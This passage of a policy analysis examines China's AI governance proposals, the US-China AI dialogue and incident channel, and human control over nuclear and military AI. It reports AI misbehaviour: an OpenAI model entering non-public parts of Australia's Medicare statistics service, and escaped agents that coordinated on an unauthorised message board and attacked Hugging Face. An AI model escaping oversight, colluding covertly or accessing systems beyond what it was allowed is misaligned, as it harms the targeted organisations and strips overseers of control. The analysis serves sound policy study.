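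Xinhua also reassured potential members that joining WAICO would not affect their cooperation with third parties or bring "unnecessary constraints and limits" (不必要的约束和限制) on their AI development. The word "unnecessary" could be read to allow necessary limits, but governments that want to build up an AI industry will take the sentence as a promise that WAICO will not interfere with them. China evidently meant the sentence to attract these governments.

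#### Votes and money

Xinhua reports that the agreement covers the organisation's structure, decision-making procedure and membership rules, but does not describe the procedure. The report says members will act on the principles of sovereign equality and consultation. These principles are compatible with several voting rules, but they make it unlikely that a majority could force an unwilling member to accept a limit on AI models. Neither Xinhua nor the Foreign Ministry says who will fund the organisation. China is the host and by far the largest economy among the members, so it will probably pay much of the cost and gain influence by doing so.

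Neither account mentions inspectors, a duty to report on frontier models, or penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Guterres cited as a model in 2023, sends inspectors into nuclear plants under agreements with individual states. WAICO's announced functions include nothing comparable. Based on the public evidence, it cannot set or enforce a binding limit on frontier AI unless its members give it new powers.

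The organisation had hardly begun to operate by November 2026. On 9 November, Xinhua quoted Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that China's early ratification showed its commitment to the "preparatory process" (筹建进程). He said China would now work to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation with the Global South. He did not mention loss of control.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

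China also supports two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence about AI's capabilities and risks, and the dialogue is a meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. Member states decided to create both in the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The Assembly set their terms of reference in resolution 79/325 (2025).

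Neither body regulates anything, and both deal only with non-military AI. The panel's annual summary is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. In the summary of its preliminary report (2026), the panel promises to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism, and calls the potential benefits of AI enormous.

The panel could still help arms control in a way that WAICO probably cannot, by assessing AI's dangers for both sides. Two rivals need to agree roughly on what is dangerous about a technology before they limit it, and neither is likely to trust the other's scientists on that. The General Assembly approved the panel by an overwhelming vote, which gives it a better claim to impartiality than an organisation that one of the rivals founded. Jackson (2026), the UN's resident coordinator in China, told an audience in Tianjin that two Chinese experts were taking part. But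 Washington rejects UN-centred governance of AI. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Washington strongly objected when the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026.

Xue denies that WAICO is meant to replace the UN in any area, calling the idea "a complete misconception". He says the UN has the legitimacy that comes with 193 members, and WAICO will turn ideas into practical action. This division of labour is reasonable in principle, but it leaves safety with UN bodies that can only study and discuss it, because the practical action planned so far is mostly training and deployment.

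### Whether any clause would restrict a Chinese developer

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to train a model far more capable than any before it and publish the weights. Under the 2023 Initiative, the company "should" keep the model under human control and make it traceable, but the Initiative is a policy statement that creates no offence and that no court could apply. The Action Plan calls for a safety framework that does not exist yet. Xi's four instruments would affect the company only through Chinese law, which Beijing can change on its own. Xinhua has said that WAICO will not hold its members back needlessly. The UN panel might discuss the model in its next report.

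The company could therefore go ahead without breaking any international commitment China has proposed in these documents, and it might even benefit from them. Xue expects Chinese companies to deploy AI systems and build infrastructure in developing countries, and to bring home ideas from the applications people develop there.

Xue's own worries would lead to tougher rules. He calls loss of control the most concerning category of AI risk, ahead of misuse and damage to society. He fears that AI could begin repeatedly improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody would know how capable it might become, and he says that this stage "must be avoided". A ban on fully automated self-improvement would limit both Chinese and American developers. But Xue is an academic giving his own opinion, and he did not propose a ban. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he explained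 the danger and did not answer the question. The Initiative, the Action Plan and Xi's speech contain nothing so specific.

China's defenders could answer that framework agreements seldom start with binding limits. The 1992 UN climate convention set no binding targets for individual countries, and the Kyoto Protocol added them for rich countries five years later. So the vagueness of the Chinese texts does not prove that Beijing would refuse a limit, but anyone who wants one would have to draft it, because the Chinese documents since 2023 do not contain one.

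### The charge of seeking influence, and the reply

Critics see the proposal as a way for China to gain influence. Outlook Business described the plan for WAICO in 2025 as a test of whether Beijing could turn economic weight into "lasting sway" over the rules for AI. Xiao reports that some people in American policy circles saw the organisation as China's response to Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain grouping. Fortune (2026) reports that Chen, who was at the Shanghai conference, took Xi's speech as a signal that China would be a reliable partner for developing countries and would not let America monopolise AI.

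This argument has considerable merit. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and China is donating the training places and regional centres. A country that builds its data centres to a common computing standard, with Chinese engineers, will find it easier to keep buying from Chinese companies. Xue openly presents the commercial gains as a benefit to both sides.

China replies that rules written by a few states lack legitimacy. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* ("What counts in global AI governance is action", 2026) that developing countries are badly under-represented and that governance lags behind the technology. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres made the same case in Shanghai, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and calling WAICO a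 "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

There is also real demand for Chinese AI. Xue's interviewer recalled an Ethiopian delegate in Shanghai who valued it because it supported Amharic, which the interviewer said has more than 100 million users. A government with such needs has good reason to sign up to China's proposals, whatever Beijing's motives are. Seeking influence does not disqualify a proposal, since every government that sponsors an international organisation hopes to gain something from it.

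The argument from legitimacy is strongest where AI affects everyone, as with jobs, languages and public services, and weaker for limits on frontier models. Every country has a claim to be heard on those limits, because every country would suffer if people lost control of such a model. But if only two countries can build the largest models, a rule that the other 191 UN members endorse will not work unless those two accept it. Xue relies on moral condemnation to enforce UN measures against countries that defy them. That may embarrass a government, but it would do little to stop a laboratory that believes it is months from a breakthrough.

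Taken strictly, the same argument would also count against a US-China deal, because only two states would write the rules. Chinese officials have not applied it that strictly. They want the UN to lead, but they have kept talking to the United States.

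## The Washington summit and Ambassador Xie Feng's call for joint brakes

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed to the talks six months earlier, at a summit in California. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department represented the United States, and Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. The two governments published separate summaries of the meeting rather than a joint statement. The White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Foreign Ministry said its officials had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and had asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

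Talks resumed under Trump with different participants. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI.

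Four days later, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong called this the two sides' first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Xie Feng left out that qualification when he told *Newsweek* about "the first AI Dialogue". He may have meant the first in a new series, but taken literally, his words imply that the Geneva talks did not take place.

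Moving AI talks from diplomats to trade officials has advantages. He Lifeng and Bessent meet often (New York was their teams' eighth round), answer directly to their leaders, and can bargain with tariffs and export rules. But AI talks now depend on trade relations, so a dispute over farm purchases could interrupt discussion of runaway AI agents. At the Washington summit the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), and put off the hardest questions, including technology restrictions.

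### Two accounts of one summit

Xi met Trump in Washington on 24 and 25 September. In his opening remarks he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The two governments did not use that phrase in what they then published about AI.

The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday night. About seven hours later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items, between drug enforcement and two pandas for Zoo Atlanta. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, which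 are almost identical.

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese Foreign Ministry, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
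| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |
| Limits on what either side may build | None reported | None |

The two governments' accounts differ most clearly on the name. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry listed no such agreement and kept writing "AI". The difference has no practical effect as long as both sides know that "super intelligence" here means ordinary AI. Elsewhere the word usually means a system far more capable than people, and an official who read it that way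 might think the channel did not yet apply to anything.

Both governments call the November meeting the "next exchange", so they evidently count the New York session as the first. They also give the dialogue the same modest purpose of exchanging views, a commitment either government can meet by attending.

Bessent later described a fuller agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary contains neither topic. Shared testing is therefore an American expectation and not yet an agreed task. It would help arms control more than anything in the two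 lists, because governments that measure dangerous abilities in the same way could later agree on a level that no model may exceed.

Trump showed no interest in going that far. At the time of the summit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Earlier in September he had told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that Bessent's dialogue came "without a commitment to slow AI development".

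Analysts disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI as a means of competing, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, was more hopeful. In Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), he argued that working-level talks and crisis mechanisms could make stability outlast the personal warmth between two leaders. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on working-level officials having substantive tasks, and the published texts give them very few.

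### What the incident channel would carry

The AI incident channel is the most concrete result of the summit. According to Berkowitz, Bessent had focused on it in the talks beforehand, so it was at least partly an American project. He described it as a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. Some commentators likened it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

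A useful alert would include the system's identity, what it had reached and whether it was still running. The most important detail would be whether anybody had ordered the system to act, because an intrusion by a runaway agent may look just like one by a foreign intelligence service from inside the victim's network.

The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. The Australian case that came up on the day of the Security Council debate suggests that defining one will be hard. OpenAI said that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

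If the model had got into a Chinese ministry's database instead, and "serious" meant serious damage, Washington would have had no reason to call. But Chinese investigators who found an American company's software inside a government system would probably suspect espionage, and a call from Washington would then be very useful. A threshold based on the risk of misunderstanding would cover this case, but it would also produce more alerts, and each one would expose something the sender would rather keep quiet.

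Speed is another difficulty. The intrusion happened in June, but Australia's prime minister did not disclose it until 23 September. Companies own most frontier models, so governments can alert each other quickly only if companies quickly report incidents to their own governments. The summit texts do not require companies to report.

Nobody has said who would answer the line, either. Trade officials negotiated it, but neither the US Treasury nor He Lifeng's trade team defends computer networks. Cybersecurity agencies know far more about intrusions, but in both countries some of the people with that expertise work closely with those who carry out intrusions, so the other side might not believe them. A sensible arrangement would probably pair a technical team with a political official who can vouch for it.

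The two armed forces also plan a memorandum on crisis communication, which appears separately from the AI channel on China's list. If an AI agent got into a military network, officials would first have to work out which channel to use.

Experience with other US-China hotlines is not encouraging, and an agreement to set one up does not oblige either side to answer calls. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed to set up a hotline for cybercrime cases, but the regular talks around it petered out within a few years. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

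Officials would also need to know what to do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A country that sent an alert would also be admitting a security failure to its main rival, and perhaps revealing what its best models can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. That seems a realistic start, though it would leave out many details the recipient would need to judge how dangerous an escaped system was.

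### The November round

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for it, although Trump and Xi were about to meet in Shenzhen. A week earlier, Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' talks may have replaced a session between officials.

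If they did, the published results were thin. Trump and Bessent spoke afterwards of joint guardrails and human involvement in military decisions, but did not specify in those remarks who would staff the incident channel or what would trigger an alert. Russian president Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, and Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three leaders' agreements covered energy and nuclear risks.

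### How Xie arrived at his message

*Newsweek* published its interview with Xie on 30 September, five days after the summit ended. He had been ambassador since 2023. In July of that year, in Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Xie Feng*, he told an American audience that as a diplomat he had to "follow the instruction of my leaders", and his later statements support this.

In an earlier *Newsweek* interview on 5 May 2026, before Trump's trip to Beijing, Xie said that meetings between the two presidents gave the relationship "irreplaceable strategic guidance" (Zhao Huanxin 2026, in China Daily's *Envoy*). He used the same phrase in Chinese (不可替代的战略引领作用) when Xinhua interviewed him in September. In the Xinhua interview, he also recalled speaking at Harvard University in April 2024 about the way forward for US-China relations. Such repeated phrases come from an approved vocabulary, so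 readers learn more from what he adds or leaves out.

Xie developed his language about AI over the summer. On 17 June 2026 he told a US-China Business Council dinner that AI must not "grow wild" or turn into a land grab (野蛮生长、跑马圈地), according to the embassy's account on Sina, a Chinese web portal. Sina tagged the speech "iron curtain" and "Star Wars", so he was probably already using both images.

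On 23 September, as Xi's visit began, *People's Daily* published an article by Xie, which the technology news site TMTPost summarised. Xie wrote that the two countries should compete to be better at driving innovation, keeping AI safe and controllable, helping civilisations learn from each other and improving global governance. Those are the four headings of Xi's July speech in Shanghai, in the same order. Xie also warned against a "silicon curtain" and an AI version of "Star Wars", the nickname of President Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme.

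He told Xinhua the same week that China wanted exchanges, dialogue and healthy competition in technology. He then listed four red lines for the United States: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. The last matters for arms control because a Chinese negotiator could easily present a ceiling on computing power as an attack on that right.

Neither the Xinhua interview nor TMTPost's summary of the article mentions brakes. Xie seems to have added the word for American readers after the summit.

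### "Guardrails and brakes"

According to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, Xie said the two countries should install guardrails and brakes together "rather than engaging in an arms race". Most of what China has proposed since 2023, such as safety tests, warning systems and emergency response, fits the description of guardrails, which are meant to make AI development safer without slowing it. A brake, if Xie meant the word literally, would limit how fast or how far developers may go, and Chinese envoys had not offered such a limit before.

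Xie did not describe a brake in the quoted parts of the interview either. He named no threshold and no activity that a Chinese company would have to stop. As evidence of progress he cited the dialogue and the incident channel, neither of which slows AI development. The word "jointly" also means China does not have to act first.

Xie said relations between the two countries "should be a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser. This picture is friendlier than Trump's, but it still gives both countries every reason to go as fast as they can. Ding Xuexiang came closer to identifying the problem at Davos in 2025, when he blamed the danger on reckless competition between countries.

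On 12 September, less than three weeks before the interview appeared, Anthropic head Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down, and announced a precautionary slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back his company's AI development that month. China's commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

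Amodei's essay was not a fair test of Xie's claim, although that reply seems to count against the claim. Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He warned that Chinese companies might otherwise pull ahead. Under his plan, the Americans would slow down voluntarily while their government held the Chinese back, which no Chinese ministry would have called a joint brake. The episode does show how Beijing reacts when someone ties a slowdown to chip controls, as many American proposals do.

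A better test would be an American offer to slow both countries equally, but Trump was not making one. So Xie, like Fu Cong at the Security Council, could ask for restraint with little risk that Washington would accept.

### No "iron curtain" around AI

Xie described American efforts to keep AI technology from China as an "iron curtain," the term Winston Churchill made famous in 1946 for the division of Europe. He urged Washington to treat AI as a "new frontier" for cooperation instead. He said the dialogue and the incident channel proved that this was possible.

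Two governments can set up an emergency line because they distrust each other, and neither has to share any technology to do it. The United States and the Soviet Union had such a line for most of the Cold War. The Foreign Ministry's list is consistent with this, since none of its eight items relaxes an American control on chips.

Xie also said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". This goes further than most arms control, which assumes that the parties will keep guarding against each other and gives them agreed ways to do it. Limits would be impossible if Beijing required an end to suspicion first, but Xie did not set that condition. He did call decoupling and "self-isolation" the "real recipe for risk", which treats the American controls as a cause of the danger. Fu had made much the same argument a week earlier. The weakness in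 both versions is that Washington could keep all its export controls and still warn Beijing about a model that had escaped.

### Openness as a source of safety

Xie's boldest claim in the September 2026 interview was about the safety of open-weight models: "Facts have proven that open source and openness do not create insecurity." In May 2025 he had focused on access, praising DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, as a hope for narrowing the digital divide in poorer countries, according to China Daily (2025).

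Xie cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its response. Xie said that an AI model had escaped in the United States and that a Chinese company's open model "came to the rescue".

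The example supports part of his case. A company that keeps its leading models closed built the escaped agents, so keeping a model's weights private does not guarantee that the developer can contain it. A defender may also have good reasons to want an open model. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) explains that users can adapt an open model to their own data and have more control over what they use it for. A company under attack can run such a model on its own machines, without sending sensitive records to an outside supplier or needing that supplier's permission.

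Dependence on closed models is a weakness for other countries too. *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, cites a Trump administration order, since reversed, that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models. A foreign hospital or bank whose defences relied on those models would have lost them overnight. Xie could also have cited this case, and it might have supported his argument better.

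But one successful defence cannot establish Xie's conclusion that openness does not create insecurity. To support it, he would have to count the cases in which attackers used open models as well as those in which defenders did. The qualities that helped Hugging Face are just as useful to a criminal, who can also run the model privately and adapt it without permission. Xie would also need to show that Hugging Face could not have managed in July with a closed model or an American open one. The published quotations from the interview do not address either point.

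During the attack, OpenAI controlled the escaped agents' models and the computers they ran on, so it was at least possible for one company to shut the agents down. If the agents had been running on open weights, nobody could have stopped every copy, so openness fits awkwardly with Xie's call for joint brakes.

Xie also mixes two meanings of openness. The Hugging Face case is about published weights, while his demand that Washington avoid decoupling and "enclosure" is about trade and technology policy. An American company obtained a Chinese model in an emergency even though American chip controls were in force, so the case gives Washington no particular reason to lift those controls. If anything, it suggests that published models can get past the barriers he was complaining about.

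China has reasons to publish its models' weights that have little to do with safety. IAPP argues that Beijing cannot afford enough computing power to serve the world's users from its own data centres, and that publishing weights shifts the cost of running the models to the countries that adopt them. Its example is the Chinese start-up Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model yet released. Publishing weights could serve China's commercial interests and still make other people safer, but accepting a brake on publishing its most capable models would hurt those interests.

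## Human control of nuclear weapons and military AI

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this from the White House readout, the US government's published summary of the meeting. China included the same point in its own readout, so both governments have publicly confirmed the agreement.

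The United States, Britain and France had already made this pledge in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to match it. China did so six months later, but Russia has not. Participants at an expert meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had now made such statements but had not agreed on what the statements meant in practice.

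If the American account is right, Trump and Xi reached a second understanding when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI.

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Shenzhen, according to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Matching points in both readouts | Television interview, 20 November 2026 | Xinhua readout, 19 November 2026 |
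| Key words | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) |
| Whose position | Both leaders' | Both leaders' | Xi's, on what the two countries should do |
| Weapons covered | Nuclear | Any, if the action is "major" | None named |
| Means of checking | None | None | None |

### Three versions from one interview

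Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI stands for "super intelligence". He then said that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

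The first version is the broadest. Read literally, it would require a person to take part in every choice a drone makes about where to fly. The last applies only to the start of a major operation, so an officer could order an attack in the morning and leave the software to choose targets for the rest of the day. Bessent did not say what makes an action major. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since it covers an officer who only watches a screen.

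Xinhua's readout does not mention military decisions. Xi addresses AI in one sentence, after drug enforcement, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. He says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The only agreement the readout lists is an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", Xi's name for the relationship as a whole. According to the readout, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

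The two accounts are compatible. Xi may have accepted a point about military operations that Chinese officials then chose not to publish. But China had already said that AI "must be kept under human control" in its readout of the September meeting in Washington, quoted by Lonergan. Xi may therefore have repeated a stock phrase that Bessent took to cover weapons.

Trump described the result differently. At the White House on 20 November, he said that he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules for AI together, according to Sputnik, which quotes him in Chinese translation. He did not mention weapons in the quoted remark. This agreement is probably what English-language reports called "joint guardrails". A day earlier, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had put the two leaders on opposite sides of the wider question of global AI regulation,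 although Trump could oppose global regulation and still want rules with China.

China does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's version, and the White House does not appear to have published a text of it. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

China's military had publicly taken a similar position eight months earlier. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that in March a defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway". He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Bessent's claim is plausible because Xi would have been agreeing to something his own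 defence ministry had already said, though this also means that agreeing would have been a small concession.

### What the words leave open

A decision to use nuclear weapons comes at the end of a long process, which relies on a system that governments call nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In the United States, NC3 includes "facilities, equipment, communications, procedures, and people", according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the Lima statement covered only the decision to use the weapons, which left the United States and China free to put AI into the rest of the system.

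Early warning systems use satellites and radars to look for missile launches, and software to help separate real launches from sunlight or rockets carrying satellites. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. His job was to assess the warning, and he had no authority to launch weapons. A government could give that job to software today without breaking the promise made in Lima to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

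War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that well-designed AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving warning and making a country's ability to strike back more resilient. A leader who trusts the sensors and knows that some weapons will survive an attack has less reason to fire early. Partly for this reason, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command "unrealistic" in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). Sun prefers to break each weapon system and conflict scenario into steps and look for the risk in each.

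Decision support is harder to regulate because a person still makes the choice. AI can summarise intelligence, predict how an enemy will react and rank possible responses. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options". If every option is a strike, choosing among them gives commanders little real control. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* cites preliminary evidence that large language models escalate in crisis simulations, which would make such menus more dangerous.

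Targeting software may find and rank thousands of possible targets for people to approve. Neither of the leaders' statements addresses this directly. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military* says that "meaningful human control", the phrase diplomats use most often for autonomous weapons, cannot capture how people and machines influence each other. A tired officer who has accepted ninety good recommendations in a row will probably accept the next one, regardless of the rules.

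Non-nuclear weapons that use AI could also threaten an opponent's nuclear command system, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025). A state that feared losing its weapons or communications might then plan to launch on warning, before the incoming attack lands. A human would still decide whether to launch, but would have less time to do so.

In American practice, having a person "in the loop" has historically meant that a decision-maker verifies and analyses what the warning and command systems report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*. This standard is useful because it defines the human's task as checking a recommendation, not just approving it. Checking takes time and requires evidence from outside the system being checked.

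### A warning with minutes to decide

A missile fired from a silo takes about thirty minutes to reach another continent. Suppose that satellites detect a launch after two minutes, and that by the fourth minute an AI system has combined the satellite and radar data and labelled the launch an attack. Officers reach the president by phone by the tenth minute. The president must give the order by about the twentieth minute for the country's own missiles to leave their silos in time, which leaves about ten minutes to decide.

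Suppose the AI detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that a real attack comes on one day in 100,000. Over a million days, the AI would detect nearly all of the ten real attacks and raise about a hundred false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms would therefore be real, even though a briefing officer could truthfully call it 99 per cent reliable.

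In a severe crisis the result reverses. If an attack were 100 times more likely on any given day, the same alarm from the same software would be real about 91 per cent of the time. The president therefore most needs to know whether the other government has a reason to attack today. That is a political judgement that radar data cannot settle, and the need for it is the best argument for involving a person in the decision.

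A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of a nuclear attack has very little time to check it. The president could ask for confirmation from a sensor that the AI did not use, call the other capital, or wait, but each of these takes minutes, and the screen may show only three ways to retaliate. If the president picks one, both governments have kept the promise they made in Lima to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though the AI classified the threat and wrote the options.

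More accurate software would help, but less than more time to decide. How much time leaders have depends on how their country plans to use its nuclear forces. A government that expects to survive a first strike and retaliate afterwards does not have to decide in ten minutes. China long planned to fight that way, but the Pentagon states in its reports on the Chinese military that China is moving towards an "early warning counterstrike", which means launching on warning of an attack. If the Pentagon is right, AI in Chinese warning systems will matter much more than it would have under the earlier approach.

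AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that such worries are exaggerated because leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not want to hand their most important decision to anyone else. Under China's "chairman responsibility system", only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a nuclear launch. This is a good argument against the fear that Beijing will let a computer launch the missiles, but it does much less to answer the fear that a computer will give Xi bad information. When one man decides alone, the information he receives matters more, and few of the people around him will want to tell him when it is wrong.

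### What the two militaries are building

Both countries are adding AI to their forces quickly. The US Defense Department's Thunderforge project offers planners "decision support tools, and automated workflows" so that commanders can make critical decisions at "machine speed", according to Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, called the Lima statement an important point of convergence, but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

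American rules on human involvement are looser than Bessent's words. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* notes that a senior official can waive the directive. It also quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who said he knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how AI should be used in nuclear command.

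Congress has made a little firmer commitment on nuclear weapons than a leaders' statement. AI Frontiers cites Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Like the leaders' statement, though, it deals with the last step, carrying out the order. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress was still calling for wider limits in the next year's act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

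The Pentagon also fell out with Anthropic over safety limits on its model Claude. cep expects similar disputes elsewhere because armed forces treat accountability as an operational burden. It is awkward for Washington to promise China human involvement while pressing its own suppliers to drop restrictions, although a government may reasonably want to set such limits itself rather than leave them to a company.

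China's push for military AI comes partly from fear of the United States. Kania (2020) traced the programme to concern about falling behind the "powerful adversary" (强敌) and to the hope that a change in technology would let China catch up. Stokes (2024) told a congressional commission that China saw AI as central to its military power. China's interest appears to have continued. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran.

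According to CNAS (2021), an American think tank, some Chinese military thinkers have expected a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for people to control. American writers call much the same thing "hyperwar". If either country plans for such a war, its officers will come to see human approval as a delay that could get their own side killed. Such planning would also make it hard to believe Bessent's assurance that the understanding has "nothing to do with competition".

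None of this breaks the Lima promise, which covers only the final order to use nuclear weapons. Both countries could agree to it because it still allows them to automate nearly everything that leads up to that order.

### Autonomous weapons and the military AI summits

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. In 2019 the group handling the talks adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, which SIPRI (2025) lists among the main international texts on military AI.

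China told this group in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not support a ban on developing them. In a 2022 working paper it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five features:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No person intervenes at any stage while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
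- It kills indiscriminately.
- It teaches itself new abilities beyond what people expected.

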